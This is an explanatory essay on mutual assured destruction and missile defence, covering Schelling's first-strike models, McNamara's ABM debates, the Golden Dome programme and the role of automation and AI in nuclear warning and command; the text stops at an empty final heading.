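# Mutual assured destruction, the difficulty of defence, and the role of AI in nuclear deterrence

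## How deterrence by retaliation works, and what a defence would have to do

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. The United States and the Soviet Union entered that condition in the 1960s, and the United States and Russia are still in it. Neither can expect to survive as a functioning country if it starts a nuclear war. It is hard to prove how much of the long peace between nuclear powers MAD explains. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, says only that the peace "arguably" rested in part on MAD.

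MAD has lasted because nobody has found a way to stop a large missile attack. The physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) writes in *Golden Dome* that the United States has spent over $500 billion on ballistic missile defence in 70 years. A 2025 American Physical Society study, which Lamb chaired, concluded that nobody had shown that any of these systems could intercept even one warhead during a nuclear attack. Lamb is also a critic of the newest attempt, Golden Dome, which the US government ordered in January 2025 to defend the homeland, partly from orbit.

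In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the arms control advocate Daryl Kimball (2026) writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring artificial intelligence into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. The question of whether a defence can work is therefore now related to the question of what a machine should be allowed to do in one.

### Punishment, denial and the second strike

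A country can deter an attack by punishment or by denial. Punishment means threatening the attacker with so much damage that no gain would be worth it. Denial means convincing the attacker that the attack won't achieve its purpose. For example, the threat of prison deters burglars by punishment, while a good lock deters them by denial.

Nuclear deterrence has mostly worked by threatening punishment, which has the great practical advantage that the deterring country doesn't need to stop any warheads. According to a 1976 Air Force teaching text, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), the country needs forces that can do terrible harm, the will to use them, and an opponent who believes it has both.

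Denial also had advocates, whose arguments Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) collected for the Pentagon in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*. Some wanted defences that would let the United States survive and recover. Others wanted more counterforce weapons, which target the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Both groups thought that Soviet leaders would fear ending the war in worse shape than the Americans more than they would fear a fixed number of casualties.

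Retaliation deters an attack only if the victim's nuclear forces could survive a first strike and still hit back, which is called second-strike capability. If two rivals each keep all their bombers on a few known airfields, whoever attacks first wins. Each side knows that the other knows this, so in a crisis both have a reason to hurry. If both hide their bombers, that reason disappears. Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the condition for it in 1960, in a line that Horowitz and colleagues quote: neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to hit back.

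Much of the expensive hardware built for nuclear forces exists because of that condition. A silo protects a missile with concrete and earth. American analysts in 1964 estimated that Soviet silos could withstand blast pressures of 200 to 400 pounds per square inch, so an attacker would have to land a warhead close to each one. A mobile launcher protects its missile by moving it away from any location the attacker has already found, and a submarine protects its missiles by hiding. Henry Rowen, in his introduction to Henry Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004), thought that perhaps the most important fact of the Cold War competition was that the Soviet Navy could not find American missile submarines. The US Navy could track Soviet ones, and the Soviets did not have large numbers of quiet submarines until the 1980s.

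Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and others argued against putting all retaliatory weapons in submarines, because an enemy facing only one kind of force could put all its effort into defeating it. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) records that some of their allies disagreed, arguing that weapons an enemy can destroy on the ground invite it to strike first, so it would be better not to have them. Launch on warning, the practice of launching retaliation when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed, is a response to the same worry. It saves the missiles in the silos, but leaders must then act on the sensor reports.

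A first strike that disarms the enemy is much harder to carry out than a second strike. The attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear forces at nearly the same moment, while the retaliator needs only a remnant of its forces to survive. In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Soviet Union had no such first-strike capability and could not acquire one in the foreseeable future, because the United States would never let its retaliatory forces shrink enough to make one possible.

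### McNamara's number and Brennan's acronym

In a Department of Defense memorandum of December 1964, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China as viable societies, even after a well-executed surprise attack on American forces. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this required, but thought it "reasonable to assume" that killing a quarter of the Soviet population (55 million people) and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough.

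The standard soon settled a little lower, at 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the period gives the calculations behind it, made by McNamara's Systems Analysis Office. One hundred warheads of one megaton each, delivered in retaliation, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would raise those shares to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, each additional warhead would add less damage because the big cities would already be destroyed.

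The number marks the point where extra spending stopped looking worthwhile. It was not based on evidence about what would deter Soviet leaders. In a 1996 interview quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, William Kaufmann, a McNamara aide, recalled that the Air Force's bomber and missile command had asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles and that McNamara wanted to know where the limit was. Kaufmann called assured destruction a white lie and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily".

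The second objective in McNamara's memorandum was "damage limitation", or protecting Americans if war came anyway. He was pessimistic about it because the Soviet Union had land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, and each could inflict severe damage alone. Even a very good defence against one would therefore help little. The Soviets could also add missiles to offset any new American defences, apparently for less money. McNamara thought they could prevent the United States from ever being sure of saving more than 80 percent of its people.

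A critic of assured destruction later added the word "mutual". Air & Space Forces Magazine credits Donald Brennan, a Hudson Institute strategist who wrote the 1972 reports with two others, with adding it in a 1969 *New York Times* article to get the initials MAD. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* also names Brennan as the source of the acronym. Brennan thought it monstrous to build a permanent system that would, by design, exterminate millions of civilians if it ever failed. Brennan accepted that the world might be stuck with it for a while, but wanted governments to look for a way out.

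The phrase was probably not Brennan's alone. In *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, from February 1969, the former vice president Hubert Humphrey (1969) used "mutual assured destruction" approvingly, as a plain description of American strategy. Brennan's own 1972 reports use "AD" instead.

### A fact about arsenals, or a policy

People who argue about MAD often mean different things by it. Some mean the fact that both countries have weapons that would survive an attack, and that neither can block the other's. Others mean the policy of deliberately keeping things that way. Rowen reduces the policy to two rules, to aim at people instead of weapons and not to defend against the adversary's weapons. Rowen points out that each rule has two possible justifications. For example, a government might decline to build a defence because it thinks defences are dangerous,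 or because it thinks they don't work. A working interceptor would refute only the second reason.

Two countries can be in a state of mutual assured destruction without adopting it as a policy. Rowen reports that Soviet leaders came to see more weapons as pointless but never accepted that vulnerability was good, and they built a missile defence around Moscow. American planners did not follow the doctrine strictly either. General Russell Dougherty, who had led Strategic Air Command, insisted that "we never targeted cities", though strikes on military targets would still have killed tens of millions of civilians.

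In the 1970s the strategist Fred Iklé called for alternatives to a doctrine of massive retaliation against civilians. According to the Congressional Record, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied that the doctrine was more flexible than Iklé made out, and that the search for alternatives to deterrence was futile because neither technology nor strategy could change the fact that each country held the other hostage. Panofsky's claim that this fact could not be changed still matters fifty years later because new technology could prove it wrong.

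The arsenals are smaller than at their Cold War peak but still large enough for deterrence by retaliation. Public estimates for early 2025 gave Russia and the United States somewhat more than 5,000 warheads each, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement, and China about 600. The New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. Kimball describes all three countries as seeking to modernise their forces, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

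If one side fired 1,550 warheads and the other stopped 95 percent of them, about 78 would arrive. McNamara's analysts expected 100 warheads to kill 37 million people. The comparison is loose, since most modern warheads are well under a megaton and many would be aimed at silos, but a success rate that would be excellent against ordinary rockets might still leave MAD in place.

### One missile, from launch to impact

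Consider a Russian Yars missile fired at Seattle. The trip takes roughly half an hour, and the defender's problem changes completely along the way.

The first phase of flight is the boost phase, when the engines burn and the missile has not yet released its warheads. It lasts two to five minutes for intercontinental missiles. By Lamb's figures, a Yars needs to burn for about 150 seconds to reach Seattle. The missile is easiest to detect and damage during this phase. Satellites can easily see its exhaust in infrared, the missile is large, and a single hit destroys every warhead on board.

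An interceptor has very little time to reach a missile before it stops burning. Lamb, drawing on a 2003 American Physical Society study, allows 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to compute an initial trajectory, and 30 to work out whether the object is a long-range missile or something else, such as a space rocket, and whether it is on a test flight or an attack. The release time, from enemy launch to the firing of the interceptor, is therefore 75 seconds. The interceptor then needs 45 to 75 seconds to arrive, so it might just reach a Yars in time. But a submarine close enough to an American city could hit it with a missile that burns for only 100 seconds. That would leave the interceptor 25 seconds to arrive, which Lamb considers practically impossible.

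The midcourse phase begins after burnout, when the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defender now has more time, and the warhead follows a predictable path. But the missile's bright plume is gone, and the target is a small warhead, possibly one of several, travelling among whatever else the missile has released. Because there is no air to slow them down, a foil balloon and a heavy warhead travel at the same speed. An attacker can send dozens of decoys with each warhead, or put the warhead itself inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. A nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind the defender's radars completely. The existing American system for this phase, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, fires interceptors from silos.

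The terminal phase lasts less than a minute, and Lamb puts it at about 30 seconds. Air resistance helps the defender in this phase because it slows light decoys more than the warhead. But an intercontinental warhead moves at about seven kilometres a second, so it covers about 200 kilometres in 30 seconds. Interceptors therefore have to be near whatever they protect. They can guard a base or a city, but defending a whole country would require interceptors near a great many bases and cities.

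### Who decides, and what a machine might do

Some of these intervals are shorter than a conversation, which is why people propose automating parts of the job. The usual terms for the degree of automation describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action; with a human on the loop, the machine acts and a person can stop it; with the human out of the loop, the machine acts unsupervised. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the first term to a 2012 Pentagon definition, and notes that governments have no agreed definitions or limits for how AI may be used in nuclear operations. The labels can also overstate human control, since a supervisor with ten seconds to understand an alarm and overrule it is nominally on the loop but may have little control in practice.

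"Machine" is also a broad term. Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, mostly software that follows if-then rules written by people. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish this from machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to run without human control in nuclear operations. Their judgement applies to the technology of that time, and AI has changed enormously since.

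It matters even more which job the machine would be doing, and there are four that people tend to lump together.

Warning means judging from satellite and radar data whether an attack is under way. Automation can process the data faster and leave leaders more time to think. It can also make the system harder for its operators to understand, and people under pressure tend to believe automated assessments presented with high confidence.

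Battle management is the software and staff that track missiles in flight, assign interceptors and order them to fire. If the defence relied on the boost phase, most of this work would have to be done in seconds. An error might waste interceptors or destroy a space rocket mistaken for a missile. That could be very dangerous in a crisis, but it is not the same as launching a nuclear weapon. Official promises to keep humans in control mostly concern nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

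Advice means telling leaders what is happening and what they could do about it. Kimball worries that commanders might receive an algorithm-generated list of options that omits the more imaginative ways out of the crisis. Because a human would still make the choice, this use of AI can pass every test of human control even while the algorithm shapes the outcome.

Retaliation means ordering the nuclear launch itself. Like warning and advice, it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. An automatic system could, in principle, strike back even if the first strike had killed everyone authorised to order a launch. Horowitz and colleagues expect risky automation to appeal most to governments that doubt their second-strike capability. They add that a regime afraid of a coup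 might also want to automate its nuclear forces, because a few trusted people could then control them without relying on the rest of the army.

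## The case for staying vulnerable

Some strategists think a country should not defend its people against a large nuclear attack, even if it could. They accept that a defence might save lives once a war had begun. But they think building one would make war more likely, and that the rival would respond in ways that cancelled most of the protection.

Nuclear rivals each rely on being able to retaliate, so a shield that protects one from retaliation makes the other less safe. Ordinary defences tend to calm rivals down. If a country digs trenches along its border, it becomes harder to invade without making its neighbours less safe.

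### The fear of going second

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

Schelling asked whether this fear could grow between two rational governments. He gave peace a value of 1 and a war that both sides start at once a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Since *h* is less than 1, both sides prefer peace. He then supposed that the other side might attack through madness or by mistake, with probability *P*. A government that waits has an expected payoff of (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and one that attacks has an expected payoff of (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better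 as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that the other will attack. If *h* is 0.9, the limit falls to 10 percent. To Schelling's surprise, the two sides' fears did not keep increasing each other in this model. Below the limit neither side chooses to attack, and above it both do.

In Schelling's model, the two sides' fears reinforced each other once he added warning systems that can mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid sets its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

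In both models, the way to make war less likely is to reduce what either side could gain by going first. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 article, argued that the Americans and Soviets shared an interest in doing so. A country could benefit from giving up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack if its rival lost the same ability. The bargain didn't require trust, since ancient despots who hated each other had made similar ones by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass.

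This reasoning led Schelling to some odd preferences. He thought a missile that could only kill civilians was less dangerous to peace than one accurate enough to destroy other missiles, because it gave its owner no reason to shoot first. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to find Soviet submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope no such way existed. He also judged defences by what they protected. He found an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb discouraging, but thought that guaranteeing the survival of a large fraction of the country's bombers and missiles might be enough for deterrence.

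### A shield that favours the attacker

Suppose two countries have 1,500 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 200. If the other country attacks first with all its warheads, 1,300 still get through, so the shield makes almost no difference.

Suppose instead that the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 85 percent of its rival's force. The rival has 225 warheads left, of which the shield stops 200 and 25 get through. The shield was nearly useless to a victim, but it stops eight-ninths of the retaliation against an aggressor. Striking first would reduce the number of warheads landing on the country by a factor of about seven without the shield and 52 with it, so in Schelling's terms the shield has raised *h*.

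The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the first strike destroys 85 percent of the warheads. If it destroyed only 70 percent, 450 warheads would survive and 250 would get through. Even 25 warheads could kill millions of people, so a sensible government would probably not be tempted to strike first. But its rival can't count on it being sensible, especially in a crisis when the rival already expects war.

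In *Dome of Delusion*, a critique of Golden Dome, Moric (2025) grants that a national missile defence might be efficient at "mopping-up" a weak retaliation after an American first strike. But he thinks such a successful first strike is unlikely, and he doubts that Russia and China would do nothing while the United States built the defence. Deaile applies Schelling's ideas to Golden Dome in *Missile Defense Reimagined* and points out that a rival that expects to lose its deterrent may feel pressure to strike before the system is ready.

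Some evidence suggests that missile defences make governments bolder, though it comes from wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, argues that Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 partly because it trusted its defences to keep Iranian retaliation tolerable. Those defences stopped 86 percent of the missiles, and at least 33 Israelis died. Bermant also gives examples of defences that helped to prevent escalation. In 2012 Israel's Iron Dome stopped enough rockets from Gaza that Israel did not need a ground offensive, and in April 2024 President Biden urged Israel to treat its successful defence against Iran as a win and not retaliate. A government that will accept one in seven conventional missiles getting through might not accept that rate for nuclear warheads.

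### What the rival does next

A country facing this shield would still want 225 of its warheads to get through after suffering a first strike, so it would need 425 to survive the strike. If it still expects to lose 85 percent of its force, it needs about 2,833 warheads in total. It would therefore have to add 1,333 warheads to offset a shield that stops 200. This buildup would also leave the shield's owner worse off if the rival attacked first, because 2,633 warheads would get through, compared with 1,500 if nobody had built the shield.

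The rival could instead hide more of the warheads it already has, for example by moving them to submarines. Raising the share that survives from 15 to 28 percent would offset the shield without any new warheads. The rival could also build weapons that go around the shield. Or it could adopt launch on warning, which is probably the quickest and most frightening option, since a false alarm could then start a war.

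| | Warheads landing on the shield's owner if it is attacked first | Warheads landing if it strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1,500 | 225 |
| Shield, and the rival does nothing | 1,300 | 25 |
| Rival builds up to 2,833 warheads | 2,633 | 225 |
| Rival hides more of its force | 1,300 | 225 |
| Rival's weapons all evade the shield | 1,500 | 225 |
| Rival launches on warning | 1,300 | 1,300 |

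Hiding missiles is the best of these options for both countries. Building more is expensive, but it doesn't necessarily make war more likely, because a first strike gets harder as both arsenals grow. In Schelling's example, a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400.

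Specialists distinguish crisis stability from arms race stability. Edward Warner, a US defence official who took part in the New START talks, defines crisis stability as a situation in which nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability as one in which nobody has an incentive to build more of them (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). A rival that responds to a missile shield by building more warheads may restore crisis stability but weaken arms race stability.

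### McNamara's prediction

In December 1966 President Lyndon Johnson met Robert McNamara and the military chiefs in Austin, Texas, to discuss an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. The chiefs wanted to protect 25 cities for $10 billion over ten years. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, said the system might save 30 to 50 million lives. According to the U.S. State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), Johnson asked whether the country would be better off if the Soviet Union didn't react. McNamara agreed, but said it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react.

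The State Department's edition leaves out McNamara's casualty estimates, which appear in another transcript of the meeting, *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966). He estimated that if the United States built the system, the Soviets did nothing in response, and the United States then struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens and only 15 million Americans would die. Looking at the system as a Soviet planner would, McNamara concluded that the Soviets would have to enlarge their forces until they could again kill about 80 million Americans after an American first strike. He expected each country to spend $30 billion to $40 billion over two decades and end up no better off.

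Wheeler replied that nobody could confidently predict what the Soviets would do. If they put more warheads on each missile, they would lose explosive power and never be sure which warheads would get through. He also thought that deterrence was a state of mind, and that an American defence would strengthen it whatever the Soviets built.

McNamara's best evidence was how his own department had behaved. The United States had responded to the Soviet defence around Moscow with the Poseidon submarine missile and other ways of getting through, and he thought it had, if anything, overreacted. The Soviet defences had cost a great deal without protecting anyone.

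The argument depends on the prediction that the Soviets would adapt to an American defence. Time's *The ABM* reports estimates that McNamara presented in 1967 for two possible systems. A $12.2 billion system might cut American deaths in an all-out war from as many as 120 million to 40 million, and a $21.7 billion system might cut them to 30 million. Those figures assumed that the Soviets would not adapt. If McNamara was wrong to expect that they would, refusing to build the system would have been a terrible mistake.

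McNamara made the case publicly in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He gave the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" as the reason for his caution about a large missile defence system, according to the transcript, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967). He then announced a small $5 billion system to defend against China, which had very few missiles. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported Pentagon estimates that a Chinese attack in the mid-1970s could kill 5 to 10 million Americans without the system and fewer than a million with it.

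McNamara saw a case for a limited defence. He had told Johnson that it could reasonably protect missile silos, or stop an accidental launch or a small attack meant as blackmail. But he worried that it would not stay limited, and in the speech he predicted strong pressure to expand it against the Soviet Union. Senator William Fulbright also thought that the "thin system" would soon be thick.

### The 1972 treaty and what followed it

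The Soviets were not immediately persuaded. McNamara explained his reasoning to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a June 1967 summit in New Jersey, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Gwertzman, Kosygin said Russia saw nothing provocative in building its ABM system.

Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one near the capital and one near a field of missile silos. In 1974 they agreed to a limit of one site each. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, while the Americans built one in North Dakota and closed it in 1976. *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, by two arms control specialists (Facini and Stewart, 2025), describes the treaty as a deliberate attempt to preserve mutual vulnerability as well as halt an arms race.

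It did the first of these better than the second. Both countries kept adding warheads during the 1970s, largely by putting several on each missile. McNamara may well have been right that large defences would have led the superpowers to build more weapons, but they had plenty of other reasons to do so.

The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But the withdrawal did not set off a general arms race. Both countries continued to reduce their deployed forces, and in 2010 they signed New START.

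One likely reason is that the United States built very little. It has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Even if each one hit its target in the example above, 181 of the 225 surviving warheads would still land. Deaile argues that Washington kept the number low, and made it public, so that Russia and China would not fear for their ability to retaliate. Facini and Stewart agree that American officials tried hard to reassure both countries, but say the effort failed.

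China had more reason to worry than Russia. When the treaty ended, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, so even a few dozen good interceptors might have weakened its retaliation after an American first strike. In 2016, the American scholars Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued that the United States should not try to preserve an ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, because that ability would add little to deterrence and would increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis.

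### Are the new Russian and Chinese weapons a response?

In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced weapons that he said would overcome American defences. On 26 October 2025 he claimed a successful test of one of them, Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor and supposedly able to fly around radars indefinitely. Three days later he announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself and attack a coastal city. Interceptors in orbit could not stop either weapon. China has developed hypersonic missiles and a system that sends a weapon partway around the Earth in orbit before bringing it down. Facini and Stewart report that both governments consider space-based interceptors among the most alarming parts of Golden Dome.

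Supporters of Golden Dome say these weapons can't be a response to it, because Russia and China began work on them years earlier, when American defences were small. Defenders of the Russian and Chinese programmes reply that the United States had been trying to escape mutual vulnerability for years before Golden Dome. Facini and Stewart write that Russia justified its new weapons "explicitly — if not legitimately" as a way past American defences.

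The dates rule out Golden Dome as the original cause, but not missile defence in general, and the designs suggest that missile defence mattered. A torpedo that has to cross an ocean is a slow and awkward way to destroy a city, and it is hard to see why a country with hundreds of ballistic missiles would want one unless it thought those missiles might someday fail to get through. But 44 interceptors could not have stopped a Russian retaliation in 2018, so Russia was either preparing for much better defences in the future or using missile defence as an excuse for weapons it wanted anyway, perhaps for prestige or bargaining.

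China's growing arsenal is even harder to interpret, because a country with few warheads that fears an American first strike has good reason to build more whether or not the United States has a shield. Bermant thinks the fear of a first strike and the fear of a shield are linked, since America's rivals see a shield against all threats as a possible prelude to a first strike.

A successful Golden Dome would make these programmes more valuable, whatever started them. Facini and Stewart expect rivals to shift towards cruise missiles, undersea weapons and other systems that give less warning than ballistic missiles. The United States could spend heavily and end up more vulnerable. Facini and Stewart suggest that Washington offer to limit its space-based interceptors if Russia and China limit their new weapons.

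### Hostages, madmen and accidents

Donald Brennan's complaint that assured destruction threatens millions of civilians by design is hard to dismiss. Schelling openly described the balance of terror as "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages". He argued that exchanging hostages may be the only way for enemies to make credible promises when they can't sue each other for breaking them.

A government's refusal to protect its own people needs a separate justification. If no shield can stop a large attack, they lose little by going without one. If a shield would work, the government is asking them to accept greater harm in a war in return for a smaller chance of war. That could be worthwhile, but nobody can measure the chances well enough to be sure. McNamara admitted to Johnson that it was extremely hard to defend a policy that seemed to deny Americans protection while the Soviets were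 spending heavily on theirs.

Another common objection is that deterrence requires rational leaders. Schelling's model doesn't assume that leaders are always rational, since *P* includes the chance that one attacks for no good reason. A lower *h* allows the other side to stay calm at a higher *P*. But this only helps to stop one government's irrationality from provoking the other. If a leader irrationally launches 1,500 warheads, the vulnerable country is destroyed, even though its policy had reduced the odds of an attack.

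Accidents are easier to deal with. A defence that could stop one stray missile, or a handful, would not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, and McNamara supported that kind of defence. But there would be pressure to expand it, and a defence too small to worry Russia might still worry a country with fewer missiles.

Historians can also object that neither superpower followed the doctrine strictly. Payne (2021), a critic of the doctrine, recounts that American official reports regularly described mutual vulnerability as stabilising. But in 1962 McNamara proposed aiming at Soviet forces and sparing cities. *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that planning for less than all-out war continued after he dropped the idea.

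This is good evidence against the idea that the two countries kept the peace by agreeing on a doctrine, but weaker evidence against the argument about shields. Counterforce weapons would destroy the 85 percent in the example, so a country that sees its rival building them has more reason to fear a shield as well.

Robert Jervis raises a more basic difficulty in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. The argument for keeping a rival's weapons safe from attack assumes that fear causes wars. The usual example is 1914, when each country's preparations for war frightened the others, although Jervis notes that historians dispute this account. But in the 1930s Britain took great care not to threaten Germany, and war still came. If the rival is aggressive, making it feel safe may be a mistake.

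The problem is worse for a country that has promised to protect allies. If the United States could not fight a nuclear war without being destroyed, the Soviets might have doubted that it would start one to save West Germany. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not accept that much crisis stability. Jervis disagreed, because a small war can get out of control even if nobody wants it to. He thought this risk could deter an attack on an ally even when both superpowers' weapons were safe from a first strike. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a local Soviet officer shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped convince President Kennedy that the confrontation had become too dangerous to continue.

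## The case for building a missile defence

Some supporters of missile defence want a shield good enough to replace the threat of retaliation. Others want a limited defence that would stop a small or accidental attack, protect the country's leaders and nuclear forces, and leave an attacker unsure of success. A country with a limited defence would still rely on retaliation to deter a large attack, so it might be worth building even if a full shield is impossible.

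### Brennan, Reagan and the full shield

Donald Brennan, who gave MAD its acronym, made an early case for defence in a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought a government should care more about keeping its own citizens alive than about being able to kill the enemy's. He also hoped the superpowers would limit their offensive weapons and put more effort into defence. In 1972 they instead restricted defences much more tightly than offensive missiles.

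Brennan's argument is hard to answer if deterrence might someday fail, because MAD would not protect people once a war began. Nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war, but if it were only one in a thousand, the chance over a century would be nearly 10 percent.

President Ronald Reagan took up the idea in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. He asked whether Americans could be safe without threatening the Soviet Union with retaliation, and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, by Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes a plan for several layers of interceptors that would give the United States more than one chance to hit each missile.

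Layered defences are attractive because the effects of the layers multiply. If each of four layers stops half of the warheads that reach it, about 97 of 1,550 get through. If each stops 80 percent, two or three get through. This calculation assumes the layers fail independently, but a software fault or a blinded sensor could weaken several at once.

SDI's aims shrank. By 1987 the Pentagon was planning a first phase that would stop only part of a Soviet attack. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards defending against limited strikes of up to 200 warheads, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993. Peters blames this on successive governments changing their priorities and funding, though the Soviet collapse had also removed the main threat.

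### Nitze's tests

In a February 1985 speech in Philadelphia, Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator advising Reagan, set two conditions for deploying a defence. The defence had to survive an attack on itself, and expanding it had to cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome it. Nitze said the United States would not deploy technologies that failed these tests.

The survival test matters especially for weapons in orbit. A satellite carrying interceptors follows a path that the enemy can calculate. If the enemy can easily destroy satellites, it can open a hole in the shield shortly before it launches its missiles. If both countries depend on fragile satellites, each has a reason to shoot first, like the householder and the burglar in Schelling's story.

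The cost test concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. If another warhead costs Russia $10 million and the United States can stop it for $5 million, Russia wastes its money by building more and might prefer to negotiate. If stopping it costs $30 million, Russia can offset any extension of the shield for a third of the price. The test counts only the cost of additions, so a shield that cost a trillion dollars to set up could still pass if each further interceptor was cheap.

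A rich country might pay for a defence that costs more than the missiles it stops, since a city is worth far more than the missile aimed at it. But Nitze's test was also about the rival's incentives. As long as adding missiles costs less than defending against them, the rival has a reason to keep adding them.

General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs Golden Dome, seems to accept part of this reasoning. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, he told senators in April 2026 that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term. He hopes newer technology will bring the price down.

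### The argument for a limited defence

Nitze's cost test assumes an attacker who will keep adding missiles, but Peters worries about one who wants to use only a few. He imagines Russia or China losing a conventional war against the United States and firing perhaps a dozen nuclear missiles at American targets. The attacker would hope to frighten Washington into a settlement without doing enough damage to provoke an all-out response. MAD is a weak deterrent to such an attack, because a president might not be willing to respond to a dozen explosions by starting a war that would destroy the whole United States.

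Peters wants a defence that could destroy at least 100 missiles. An enemy could still overwhelm it, but only with an attack so large that the United States would almost certainly retaliate massively. Peters concedes that no country has tried this kind of coercion. An enemy might also avoid the defence by attacking an American base abroad.

A defence doesn't have to be very reliable to spoil a small attack. Suppose an attacker wants to kill a country's leaders by destroying four command posts, and the attacker's missiles always work. If the country has no defence, the attacker needs four warheads. If a defence stops each warhead half the time, the chance that all four get through is one in 16. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying every post, an attacker that sends the same number of warheads at each must send six per post, or 24 in total.

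Russia could easily spare 24 warheads, but an attack that large would lose much of the secrecy of a small one. North Korea would find it harder to spare that many. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites an American intelligence projection that North Korea will have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. With one warhead on each, the attack would use about half of them.

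Defending missile silos can be even more efficient, because the defender doesn't need to save them all. Suppose a defender has 100 silos and 20 perfect interceptors, and secretly chooses which 20 silos to protect. An attacker who sends one warhead at each silo leaves 20 missiles intact. To destroy them all, the attacker has to send a second warhead at every silo, because it doesn't know which ones are protected. The 20 interceptors therefore make the attacker use 100 more warheads. This strategy doesn't work for cities, because no government would be content to save 20 out of 100.

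American submarines already guarantee that many warheads would survive an attack, so protecting silos would add little. Protecting leaders and command posts may be more useful, because submarine crews need someone to order them to fire. Peters argues that defences give leaders more time and options in a crisis. A president who expects to survive the first few minutes has less need to launch on warning. Their government also has less reason to automate retaliation, if Horowitz and colleagues are right that automation appeals most to governments that doubt they could strike back after a nuclear attack.

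In *Defending America*, David Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, combines the strategic argument with Brennan's moral one. He argues that a stronger defence would complicate any attacker's plans, reduce the value of nuclear threats, and save lives if deterrence failed by design, accident or miscalculation. But he calls for a defence against every type of missile from any country, which is much more than these arguments require. Peters also thinks the system should be able, or at least seem able, to defeat several waves of attack during a long war. That could require several times as many interceptors as stopping 100 missiles once.

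### Golden Dome's promises and its first stage

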